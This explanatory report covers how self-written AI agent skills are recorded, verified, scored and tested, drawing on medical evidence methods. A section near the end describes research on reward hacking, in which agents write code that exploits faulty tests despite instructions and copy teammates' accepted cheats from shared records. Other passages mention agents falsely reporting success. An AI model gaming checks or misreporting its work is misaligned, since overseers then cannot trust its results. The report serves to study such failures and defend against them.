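# Governing the instructions AI agents learn for themselves: when to trust, revise and withdraw them

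## Instructions that agents write for themselves, and the parallel with medical guidelines

A learned instruction is a procedure that an AI agent writes from its own past work and follows in later sessions. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, reading a request, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and using the results to choose the next step. The practice is new. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers on procedures that agents store and reuse, 103 of them from 2026.

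A learned instruction can be wrong from the start, fit only the case it came from, or stop working when a supplier changes its software. So a person or a fixed procedure has to decide when an agent should trust an instruction, when to revise it, and when to withdraw it (take it out of use but keep the record). Medicine has explicit methods for making the same three decisions about treatment guidelines.

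### How an agent learns while its model stays the same

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. In most deployed agents, the weights don't change between tasks. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that every run starts from the same weights and prompt, so a successful run does nothing for the next one. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

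Developers could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its successful runs. Chalef and colleagues list the drawbacks: each change in a process requires another round of training, the result works for only one model, and people find it hard to inspect or undo. Developers can instead leave the model as it is and change the text it reads.

An agent's session leaves a trace, which records its actions in one attempt at a task, what it observed after each action, and the outcome. A model, often the same one, reads the trace and writes a short lesson. A program stores the lesson outside the model, as a text file or a database entry. In a later session, the program adds to the prompt either the lesson or a note about where to find it. The model's weights don't change, but it behaves differently because its prompt is different.

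Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for agents that write their own instructions. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, stored successful programs in a library and reused them. ExpeL wrote rules based on its successful and failed attempts.

The weak point is how the lesson is written. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, observe that a trace usually carries a single label, success or failure. The model that writes the lesson therefore has to guess which of the many actions brought about the result and under what conditions. In one of their cases, from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, ExpeL had produced a rule that a task involving a lamp is over once the object sits beside the lit lamp. The run from which the rule came contradicts it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task that it solved without any memory.

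Lee and colleagues also tried to count such cases. They collected 355 failures, across five ways of giving an agent memory, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge compared each failed run with a run without memory and traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The most common cause, in 70 of these cases, was that the lesson was wrong. In 41 cases the lesson was sound but did not apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused a valid lesson, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. This split is approximate because it depends on a model's reading of long records and because agents vary from run to run for no visible reason.

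### An invented example: the refund that timed out

In this invented example, an online shop's support agent has to refund a customer 40 euros. It sends the request to the payment provider and gets no reply within 30 seconds, so it sends the request again. The provider confirms the refund, and the agent closes the ticket as solved. From this one success it writes an instruction for later sessions: "If a refund times out, send it again."

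In that case the advice was right, because the first request had never reached the provider. But the agent sees the same timeout when the provider has received the request and paid the customer, but its reply was lost. Sending the request again can then pay the customer twice.

Suppose that out of every 100 40-euro refunds that time out, 90 never reached the provider and 10 did. If the provider pays every request it receives, an agent that follows its instruction in all 100 cases pays ten customers twice, which costs the shop 400 euros. Nothing looks wrong that day, because all 100 tickets end with a confirmation. The accounts department finds the double payments five days later, when it compares the shop's books with the bank's. By then the agent may have followed the instruction many more times, and each closed ticket has looked like further evidence that the instruction works.

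### Transcripts, facts and instructions

Agents store more than instructions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what they store using terms from psychology. Episodic memory holds records of particular events, semantic memory holds facts and concepts, and procedural memory holds routines for getting things done. In the invented shop, the transcript of the 40-euro ticket is episodic. "This provider accepts refunds for 90 days" would be semantic. The sentence about sending the request again is procedural.

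Transcripts are the most faithful of these, and an agent could simply reread them. But Chalef and colleagues object that a transcript is long, is full of details from one case, and may contain data that a later user must not see. These are reasons to condense it.

A stored procedure is commonly called a "skill", and a collection of skills from which an agent selects is a skill library. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four parts, *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* is the policy that determines the actions, *T* is the condition for stopping, and *R* is the interface, meaning the name, inputs and outputs through which an agent calls the skill. The refund instruction does badly by this standard. It has a loose condition, only one action and no stopping rule, so an agent that meets a second timeout could send a third request, and a fourth.

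The line between facts and instructions is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026), which describes the coding assistant's memory, gives the example of an agent that reviews a code change and notices the same version number in three files. The agent stores the fact that the numbers must match, along with their locations and a reason. This memory is worded as a fact about the code, but its purpose is to make the next agent that edits one of the files edit the other two as well.

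Even so, there are good reasons to expect more harm from a wrong instruction than from a wrong fact. An agent weighs a fact along with everything else it has read, whereas an instruction already contains the decision. Chalef and colleagues argue that a skill an attacker has tampered with is more dangerous than a tampered memory record, because the agent follows the skill, often with tools that change data, send messages or move money. The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how stored material comes to authorise action. An agent can repeat a procedure from one successful run in a situation that it no longer fits, and people rarely check where the procedure came from or which situations it was meant for.

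Facts are also easier to check than advice. In its test repositories, GitHub planted false entries that cited irrelevant or non-existent lines of code. Its agents looked up the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries in all the test cases. An agent can't look up whether "send it again" is good advice. Checking that requires outcomes, and in the refund case the outcome that matters arrives after five days.

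This argument is based on how agents work, and a wrong fact can do damage too. Ding and colleagues mention a stored preference that silently determines the default settings of a tool call. A wrong account number in the shop's memory would misdirect money as surely as a wrong procedure.

### Systems in use and in research

Products from four companies show how this is done outside research labs. Zep Agent Skills, which Chalef and colleagues built at Zep AI, turns traces into skills. It accepts a success as evidence for a new skill only if a tool, an authorised person or an outside system has confirmed the success.

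GitHub Copilot Memory stores facts about a code repository and individual users' preferences, rather than full procedures. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot checks each repository fact against the code it refers to before using it.

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents. Its memory, still in beta, is a directory of text files that the agent reads and edits. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change creates a new version, so developers can see who changed what. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a companion feature, in research preview, that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions and writes a reorganised copy, leaving the original unchanged.

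Nous Research's Hermes Agent writes skills from its own experience. Its maintenance program, described in the company's *Curator*, archives skills that have gone unused for a long time, and the user can restore them.

Three research systems treat evidence in more depth. In *From Memory to Skills*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present MSCE, which keeps traces, procedures and facts about the environment in separate layers. A procedure becomes a callable skill only if the procedure has supporting traces, an estimated benefit and a recent record that fits it. WikiTrace, by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent can look up that run before acting. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) start from a finding that skills written by models bring no gain on average, which they attribute to poor upkeep. In their system, *Ratchet*, a single model with fixed weights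 writes, retrieves, curates and retires its own skills.

These designs differ in when instructions are written. Copilot's agents write an entry in the middle of a task by calling a tool, Hermes Agent runs a review in the background about every ten turns, and Zep's service works from finished attempts. The designs also differ in how much text reaches the prompt. In GitHub's 2026 account, the most recent entries for a repository go straight into the prompt, and WikiTrace supplies all its lessons at once. Zep's agents first see only a skill's name, description and conditions of use, and read the full procedure if it seems to apply. A long list in the prompt gives every instruction a chance to influence the agent, whereas with a short index, whether an instruction is read depends more on a few descriptive words.

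### Medicine's version of the problem

A doctor who gives a patient a drug and sees the patient recover learns only a little about whether the drug works, because the patient might have recovered anyway. A published account of one such patient is called a case report, and medicine has stronger kinds of evidence.

In an observational study, researchers compare people who received a treatment in ordinary practice with people who did not. The weakness of this method is that the researchers do not choose who gets the treatment. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are strong enough to tolerate it, those patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the drug. A randomised trial removes this problem by assigning the treatment at random. The groups are then alike on average, even in respects that nobody has measured, so if their results differ by more than chance can explain, researchers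 can attribute the difference to the treatment. However, trials are slow and expensive, they often leave out the oldest and sickest patients, and a six-week trial cannot detect a side effect that takes two years to appear.

In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on one question using a search method they fix in advance, judge the quality of each study, and combine the results where that makes sense. A guideline is a document in which a panel turns such reviews into advice for practice. Each piece of advice, called a recommendation, covers what to do for particular patients in a particular situation. To make a recommendation, the panel has to consider the evidence, weigh benefits against harms and costs, and take into account what patients would want. Many panels use GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence is, and some publish living guidelines, in which they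 update individual recommendations as new evidence appears.

In these terms, a trace resembles one patient's record and a learned instruction resembles a recommendation. The support agent in the invented example went straight from a trace to the instruction "If a refund times out, send it again", which is worded as general advice but has only as much evidence behind it as a case report.

Both fields face the same underlying problem. People or programs draw advice from past cases that are few or unrepresentative, or that ended before the harm appeared. The advice is then used by others who never saw those cases, such as a doctor in another hospital or a Copilot agent that acts on what a different Copilot agent noticed. The advice can also become outdated, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug or a payment provider changes how it handles repeated requests. GitHub regards this as the core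 difficulty for its memory system, since a convention that an agent observed in one branch of the code may later change or never reach the main version.

The comparison with medical guidelines has two limits. A guideline panel may deliberate for a year or more, and its readers are trained people who can depart from a recommendation when a patient does not fit it. An agent can write an instruction in seconds and follow it on the next task, without a trained person checking whether it fits. But agents are far easier to experiment on than patients, because a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The shop could set up a copy of its payment system, stage a hundred timeouts, and run each one with and without the instruction.

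## Recording the evidence behind an instruction

In the invented shop, the support agent's instruction reads "If a refund times out, send it again." To judge it, a reviewer needs to know which tickets it came from, whether anyone checked that each customer received exactly one payment, and how the payment provider treated repeated requests at the time. Many skill libraries lack this information. According to Li, developers often write skills once, rarely version them, and connect them only weakly to the traces that would show whether a skill still works.

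### What to store

The most basic item to record is a link from the instruction to its source traces. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, treats a stored memory as evidence in its own right, since an agent may later use it to support a claim, choose a plan or fill in a tool call. People should therefore be able to inspect where the memory came from, how long it stays valid, what it conflicts with and which later actions it influenced. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory module that keeps the original episodes as evidence and connects each stored fact to its episode. GitHub Copilot's citations of code lines also link instructions to their evidence.

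A link alone doesn't show how good the source was. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system in which each record also holds a verifier's judgment, a confidence level and the time of verification. A separate field holds the status visible during the run, such as a passed public test or a tool error. In the shop, the status field would contain "provider confirmed the refund", and the verifier's field would record whether the customer received one payment or two.

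The record also needs to state when the instruction applies. Zep Agent Skills has separate fields for when to use a skill, when not to use it, what must be true beforehand, and the tools and environments where it applies. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that applied a lesson where it didn't fit. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the agent had a sound lesson about contacts who ask for information by text message and expect an answer. In a new task, a contact asked for an online order and a payment request but didn't ask for a reply. The agent cited the lesson and texted him a confirmation anyway. The message changed phone records that the task gave it no reason to touch, so the agent failed a task it had solved without memory.

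Model and tool versions belong in the record because evidence from one model may not hold for another. In Lee and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar Minecraft crafting tasks, rules written by the ExpeL method lowered one model's success rate from 56.3% to 51.0%. With a second model, which built its rules from its own runs, the rate rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, although that result varied widely between trials. Tools change too. If the shop's payment provider starts to ignore repeated requests with the same reference number, the shop will need the provider's software version in each trace to tell which traces are out of date.

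Medicine has a long checklist for the same purpose. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, tell reviewers to note the treatment in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, how long researchers followed the patients, and how and when they measured each outcome. Reviewers should also note whether researchers looked for side effects systematically or relied on people to report them. The same distinction matters in the shop, where "no double payments" means almost nothing unless somebody compared the books with the bank.

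### Who confirmed the outcome

An agent can report success on a task that it failed, so Zep, as Chalef and colleagues explain, stores the outcome separately from its verification. The calling program reports the outcome as success, partial success, failure, abandonment or unknown. That outcome may be unverified, vouched for only by the agent itself, or independently confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a test suite. Only independent confirmation counts as strong verification.

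Zep sets the strength of a verification based on who submits it, and ignores any strength the submitter claims. An agent's verification never counts as more than a self-report. A tool or outside system must be on a register of verifiers, which also fixes the strengths it may assert, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. When a customer imports scores from a monitoring platform, a person chooses the threshold that turns a score into a success or failure, and the scores count as strong only after a person has registered the import as a verifier.

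These rules stop an agent from marking its own work, but they depend on choosing a sensible verifier. In the invented example, the provider's confirmation comes from an outside system, so the shop could register the provider as a verifier. Every closed ticket would then count as strongly verified, including the ten in a hundred where the customer was paid twice. The confirmation is genuine, but it only proves that the provider accepted a request. The accounts department would be a better verifier, although the shop would have to wait five days. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that Zep authenticates the origin of a verification but does not prove that the verification is true. When two verifications of the same trace conflict, Zep does not automatically admit skills from that trace.

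Zep also requires a source for each claim in a skill. After a trace closes, a language model summarises what the agent tried, what worked and what went wrong, and cites the events behind each statement. Ordinary code then deletes any statement that it can't match to an event. Zep uses the summaries to find relevant attempts, but never as evidence. When a model drafts a skill, each claim must cite events in the original traces, and a second model role judges whether those events support it. Zep also lists the traces it read and those it left out, so a reviewer can tell missing evidence from evidence that did not support the skill. If someone deletes a source trace, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable.

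Citations make a skill easier to check, but a cited skill can still be wrong. The refund instruction would pass a simple citation check because the trace contains a request, a timeout, a second request and a confirmation, in the right order. However, the advice depends on whether the first request reached the provider, which the trace does not show.

### Counting attempts

An agent that fails at a task, then retries and succeeds, leaves two traces of the same task. Zep therefore groups a first attempt and its retries into an attempt family and counts families, so the failure and the successful retry count once as support for an instruction.

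Suppose that the invented shop has six traces in which a refund timed out:

| Trace | Ticket | Reported outcome | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Failure: the session ended after the timeout | Accounts department (no payment) |
| 2 | A, retry | Success | Accounts department (one payment) |
| 3 | B | Success | Accounts department (one payment) |
| 4 | C | Success | Accounts department (one payment) |
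| 5 | D | Success | Accounts department (one payment) |
| 6 | E | Success | Only the agent |

Traces 1 and 2 belong to the same ticket, so the six traces cover five tickets. The agent closed ticket E yesterday and the accounts department has not checked it yet, which leaves four verified attempts. Ticket E may become the fifth next week, or it may turn out to be a double payment.

Cochrane has a mandatory rule of the same kind. One study can lead to several journal articles, conference abstracts and registry entries, and reviewers must collate them so that they count each study only once. This can be difficult because two reports of one trial may have no authors in common and may even give different results. Li and colleagues suggest matching reports by registration number, location, dose, dates and number of patients.

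Even experts sometimes count the same evidence twice. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, collected examples from analyses in leading journals that pooled the results of several studies. One analysis included a trial of a lung drug and also an earlier pooled analysis that already contained that trial. Another used a trial on children's ear infections, which had given a short course of antibiotics to 197 patients and two different long courses to 178 and 189. The analysts appear to have entered it as two trials, with 375 and 386 patients, which counted the short-course patients twice and raised the total from 564 to 761. Such errors can change a conclusion. Chau, Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues (2026), in *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, cite a well-known case in which hidden duplicate publications inflated a treatment's apparent benefit by 23%.

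Agent developers can identify overlapping evidence more easily than medical reviewers because a program can label every trace with a ticket number when the task begins. But ticket numbers don't reveal every kind of overlap. Senn also describes an analysis of animal experiments that treated rat pups from the same litter as independent, although littermates resemble each other. Refund tickets can be related in a similar way. If tickets B, C and D all timed out during one ten-minute breakdown at the provider, their common cause means that together they reveal little about timeouts on an ordinary day. They would still count as three under Zep's attempt families. A reviewer could spot the problem if the record included the time of each event and the state of the provider's service.

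### Fixing the test before the result

The count can also mislead when someone chooses what to count after seeing the results. To guard against this, medical researchers use prospective registration, entering a trial in a public register and declaring its main outcome in advance. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) describes how medical journal editors have required registration as a condition of publication since 2005, though many trials still go unregistered or are registered late. Under the editors' rule, researchers must register a trial by the time the first patients enrol.

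Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which were registered. Registration may not fully explain the drop, since other things changed over those decades, including the supply of new heart drugs. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

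The shop could likewise decide, before the agent starts, that a refund counts as a success if the bank shows exactly one payment after five days. By that test, the instruction succeeds in 90 of the 100 invented timeouts. If the shop picked a measure afterwards, it might choose closed tickets, which would give 100 out of 100. Zep provides some of these safeguards, because a verifier has to be registered before its results count as strong, and an attempt that ends as "abandoned" or "unknown" can still leave a trace. Without traces of such attempts, an agent's record would have the same gap as the medical literature, where disappointing results are less likely to appear.

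The record should include failures, though it is harder to say what they prove. Zep builds skills only from strongly verified successes. A failed attempt can support an entry about what may go wrong, but not a step in the procedure. This rule is cautious, but it can leave out useful steps, since a failed run may contain several that worked. Chalef and colleagues plan to extract skills from the parts of failed runs that a verifier has checked.

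### Giving the agent a way back to the source

Zep shows its citations to human reviewers and by default gives agents a version without them. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace lets the agent look up the evidence while it works.

WikiTrace has three linked layers: unedited traces of past runs, summaries and lessons. A model reads each run and its result, summarises why the run succeeded or failed, and extracts up to three lessons. Each lesson is a separate document that records the advice, when it applies, the run it came from and whether that run succeeded. It links to the summary and the trace. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes lessons, so contradictory ones can coexist, but each has a single known source.

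At the start of a new task, the agent receives every lesson and a list of the three most similar past runs. It is prompted to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks necessary detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to go back to the sources whenever an action fails.

The case for this design rests partly on the 355 failures described earlier. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one (20%), and found no link to memory in the other 171. To blame an item, the judge had to find that the agent's reasoning referred to it or that the agent's actions followed its steps. The judge also had to quote the logs word for word, and a program checked the quotations. This rules out made-up quotations, but an agent's written reasoning may not be what drove its actions.

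A more direct test compared WikiTrace with the same lessons without their sources. Lee and colleagues ran both on eight sets of tasks, which ranged from simulated household chores to retail customer service, three times each. They reported the average score and two further measures. Let *B* be the majority result of three runs without memory and *M* the result of a run with memory, where 1 is success and 0 is failure. Then:

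Gain = Pr(*M* = 1 | *B* = 0)

Regression = Pr(*M* = 0 | *B* = 1)

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. An average can hide Regression, because a memory that fixes ten tasks and breaks five raises the average by as much as one that fixes five and breaks none.

Agents also vary by chance, so the researchers reran the agent without memory and scored those runs in the same way:

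| | Average score | Regression | Gain, in points above the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) | 0 |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% | 27 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% | 35 |

The lessons alone account for 7.5 of the 10.7 points that WikiTrace adds to the average score, and the links account for the other 3.2. In the rerun, the agent had no memory and failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved before, so a raw Regression of 6.5% does not prove that the lessons did net harm. The three older memory methods in the comparison had a Regression about as high as the rerun's or higher.

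The links seem to work as the researchers intended. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 13 of WikiTrace's failures among the 355, compared with 26 for the same lessons without links. Agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In 43% of the runs where an agent opened one, the source led the agent to change its plan, most often by correcting a lesson.

However, the agent with links also had a prompt that told it to question its lessons. Even in runs where it never opened a source, it outscored the agent without links by 0.6 to 12.4 points, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading the lessons more sceptically. Testing a third version with the sceptical prompt but no links would separate the two effects.

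Retail customer service, the set of tasks closest to the refund example, gives weaker support. The agent without memory scored 86.8, while the three older methods and the unlinked lessons scored lower, between 82.5 and 86.4. WikiTrace scored 88.2, but its score varied by several points between trials. Still, it was the only method that did not score below the agent without memory in any of the eight sets.

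The experiment also gives a reason to keep failed runs. On two of the benchmarks, Lee and colleagues built memories from successes only, from failures only, and from both. Agents did better with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and best with both. But when agents couldn't look up the source of the lessons, lessons from failures alone also produced the highest Regression, 9.3% on Minecraft crafting and 9.4% on science experiments. With links to the source, these figures fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. A model that explains a failure is guessing at the cause, and the next agent can check that guess against the trace.

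WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much per task as the unlinked lessons, a small increase for what it adds. Two other limits matter more in practice. First, the prompt contains every lesson, so it grows with the memory, and the researchers tested only memories built from about 40 to 50 runs per benchmark. Second, a real shop's raw traces contain other customers' names and payments, which an agent should not read while serving someone else. The shop could give agents traces with the personal details removed, or reserve the links for reviewers, as Zep does.

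### When the check itself can be gamed

All of this assumes that the agent did not pass its checks by exploiting flaws in them, which researchers call reward hacking. The trace of a run with reward hacking looks excellent because an independent test suite has confirmed the result, so a program that learns from verified successes could turn the exploit into an instruction.

Vaid (2026) studied how such tricks pass between agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while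 the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was added to the instructions of single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. In one experiment, adding a note that auditors had overturned the verdict reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 still cheated.

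These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because honest work could not pass in the situation tested and most of the experiments used one model. Models also differ greatly, which is another reason to record which model produced a trace. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

It is also unclear how much the effect carries over to stored instructions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring, because a learned instruction is more like the notes than the conversation. But those notes came from a single earlier problem, whereas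 a skill library collects whatever passed across many tasks. Vaid considers the effect of an accepted cheat in a shared memory an open problem.

The record should therefore store which check the agent passed and whether the agent could see it. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it also passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed. Allowing reversals requires a record that people can correct later and that keeps both the original verdict and the reversal.

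The advice to keep failures carries a risk. A reviewer needs to see the rejected cheat, but an agent that reads it may copy it, and WikiTrace gives the agent access to failed runs. Nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading. Until someone does, it seems safer to keep such traces where reviewers can read them but working agents can't.

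## Measuring whether an instruction helps

Once the invented shop has recorded verified outcomes, it can count how often a refund succeeds when the agent follows its instruction to resend a timed-out refund. Suppose the agent has done so 20 times, and in 18 cases the bank shows exactly one payment after five days, a success rate of 90%. Some of these refunds might have gone through anyway. The effect of the instruction is therefore the difference between this rate and the rate the agent would have achieved on the same refunds without it.

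### Scores built on success rates

Several memory systems score an instruction by its successes. In MSCE, Tang and colleagues estimate a skill's reliability with a smoothed success rate:

reliability = (passes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a single result can't push the score to 0 or 1. For the refund instruction, the formula gives 19/22, or 0.86. MSCE's default threshold for regular use is a score of 0.6 after at least one trial, so a skill that succeeds in its first trial qualifies with a score of 0.67.

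Zep Agent Skills has two scores, and both count only uses whose success or failure has strong verification. The first, called the trust value, is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, which is a range of true success rates that fit the observed results reasonably well. If *p* is the observed success rate, *t* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96, then:

trust value = [*p* + *z*²/(2*t*) − *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*t* + *z*²/(4*t*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*t*)

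The refund instruction gets 0.70. One success in one trial would give only 0.21, so this score is far more cautious than MSCE's when there is little evidence.

The second score, the search weight, affects how high a skill appears when an agent searches the library:

search weight = (*k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

The skill has support from *n* attempt families, and agents succeeded in *s* of its *t* trials. The starting estimate is *n*/(*n* + 1), which counts as much as *k* trials. The refund instruction has four verified attempt families, so it starts at 0.8. Agents succeeded in 18 of its 20 trials, so if *k* is 5, its search weight is (5 × 0.8 + 18)/(5 + 20), or 0.88.

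The same 20 refunds therefore give scores of 0.86, 0.70 and 0.88. The formulas treat small samples differently, but none of them counts refunds handled without the instruction. An instruction to thank the customer by name would get the same scores if the agent followed it in the same 20 cases.

One model can have a higher success rate than another even though skills helped it less. In tests by Chalef and colleagues, one model with skills passed 98.0% of the everyday app tasks in AppWorld, 5.2 percentage points more than without them. Another model with skills passed only 21.6% of a set of bank customer-service tasks, but skills had added 8.5 points. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled evaluation can estimate a skill's causal effect.

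MSCE also computes a "gain" that does involve a comparison:

gain = *V*(with) − [*m* × *V*(without) + 5 × 0.5] / (*m* + 5)

*V*(with) is the average value of the traces linked to a procedure, and *V*(without) is the average value of the *m* other traces in the same pool. The formula adds five imaginary traces with a value of 0.5 so that a few comparison traces can't change the result much. Tang and colleagues describe the gain as a heuristic and say it does not estimate a causal effect.

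There are two reasons for caution. The other traces come from the same episode or from the evidence behind the procedure, so they are not repeats of the same task without it. Also, once a procedure has three or more linked traces, MSCE gives high-value traces more weight in *V*(with), but not in *V*(without). Suppose, for example, that each refund leaves one trace, worth 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With 18 successes in 20, *V*(with) is 0.985 instead of 0.90. If 17 of 20 other refunds succeeded, the second half of the formula equals 0.78. The gain is about 0.21, although the success rates differ by only 0.05. If both groups had succeeded 17 times out of 20, the gain would still be about 0.20, and MSCE requires only a gain above zero.

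### Control runs and sample size

A control run is the same task done without the instruction. Suppose that the shop carries out 20 of them, in which the agent decides for itself what to do after a timeout, and that 17 succeed. The estimated effect is 90% minus 85%, or 5 points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two independent groups is:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.85 × 0.15/20)

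The range is about −15 to +25 points, so the 40 runs are compatible with an instruction that does serious harm or one that helps a great deal.

The shop can work out in advance how many runs it needs. By convention, researchers want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The approximate number of runs in each group is:

runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

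Detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 85% takes nearly 700 runs per group, or almost 1,400 in total. A shop with ten refund timeouts a week would need more than two and a half years to collect that many, and its payment provider could easily change its software in that time. Larger effects need far fewer runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting an improvement from 85% to 95% would take about 140 runs per group.

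Using the same tickets in both groups also helps. Suppose that the 20 runs with the instruction and the 20 without it covered the same 20 staged tickets:

| | Succeeds without it | Fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with it | 16 | 2 |
| Fails with it | 1 | 1 |

Only the three tickets whose results changed give evidence of which way the effect goes, and these are the changes that Gain and Regression count. The other 17 had the same result both times. If results continue to differ on 15% of tickets, the shop needs about 470 pairs to detect a 5-point effect. If they differ on only 7%, with better results under the instruction on 6% and worse results on 1%, about 220 pairs are enough.

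The shop would learn more from new tickets than from repeating the same few. It could run each of its 20 tickets 35 times and have 700 runs per group, but it would still know only about those 20 tickets. For this reason, Chalef and colleagues treated each task, with all its runs, as one unit when they calculated intervals for the banking tasks.

### When the reason for using an instruction affects the result

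More data does not help if the cases with the instruction differ in other ways from the cases without it. A common form of this problem in medicine is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug, such as severe illness, also affects how the patient does. A drug given mainly to the sickest patients can look harmful even when it helps.

An invented hospital shows how. Its drug raises the recovery rate of severely ill patients from 60% to 70%, and that of mildly ill patients from 90% to 95%. Doctors give it to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones:

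| Patients who recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 75 of 100 (75%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

The drug helps both groups, but overall the patients who took it did 9 points worse. With ten times as many patients, the hospital would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing patients of similar severity, as in the first two rows, but only if someone recorded severity accurately. They can also assign the drug at random, which doesn't require those records.

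The same bias arises when agents look up an instruction because a task is already going badly. The shop's agent consults its refund instruction only after a timeout, and refunds that time out go wrong more often than other refunds. A dashboard comparing refunds handled with and without the instruction would make the instruction look harmful.

The bias can also make an instruction look more helpful than it is. In one part of Zep's evaluation, on office and IT tasks, agents that read the skill made from the same task passed 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Agents that read only other skills passed 28% to 47% of the time. But Zep makes skills only from successes, so a task has its own skill only if a stronger model had already solved it, and such tasks are easier. In the controlled comparison, skills added 11 to 18 percentage points on the tasks that the stronger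 model had solved, a real benefit but much smaller than the gap of about 35 points between the two groups of agents.

### Replaying tasks and assigning instructions at random

The closest medical equivalent to replaying a task is the crossover trial, in which each patient takes both treatments, one after the other. It works only if the illness is stable and the first treatment wears off completely. Replaying a task with a software agent avoids both problems because a program can reset the agent's files, tools and memory before each run.

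In a replay, a control run from last month may not be comparable with a test run from today, because companies update the services through which they supply models. Chalef and colleagues therefore ran both groups at the same time.

Some tasks can't be replayed faithfully. A reset doesn't undo the consequences of a real payment, so the shop would have to use a copy of the payment system. The copy must handle repeated requests as the real provider does, but the shop may not know how the provider handles them. If its engineers assume that the provider ignores duplicates, the refund instruction will pass every test, even if they are wrong. Tasks that involve people are also hard to replay. The banking tasks in Zep's evaluation use a language model to play the customer, and real customers may be less predictable. Zep leaves tests of new skills to its customers because running them itself would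 require a safe test environment and working credentials for every customer's application.

When replay is impossible, the shop can run an experiment on its live work, with a program deciding at random for each timeout whether the agent has access to the instruction. This removes confounding, but the shop still has to wait for enough timeouts, and some customers will get the worse treatment. The agents without access must also have no other way to see the instruction, such as through a colleague's notes.

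The shop should then compare all the refunds in each group, including those in which the agent had access to the instruction but ignored it. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Counting only the refunds in which the agent chose to read the instruction would bring back the bias that randomisation had removed.

### Skills written by people and by agents

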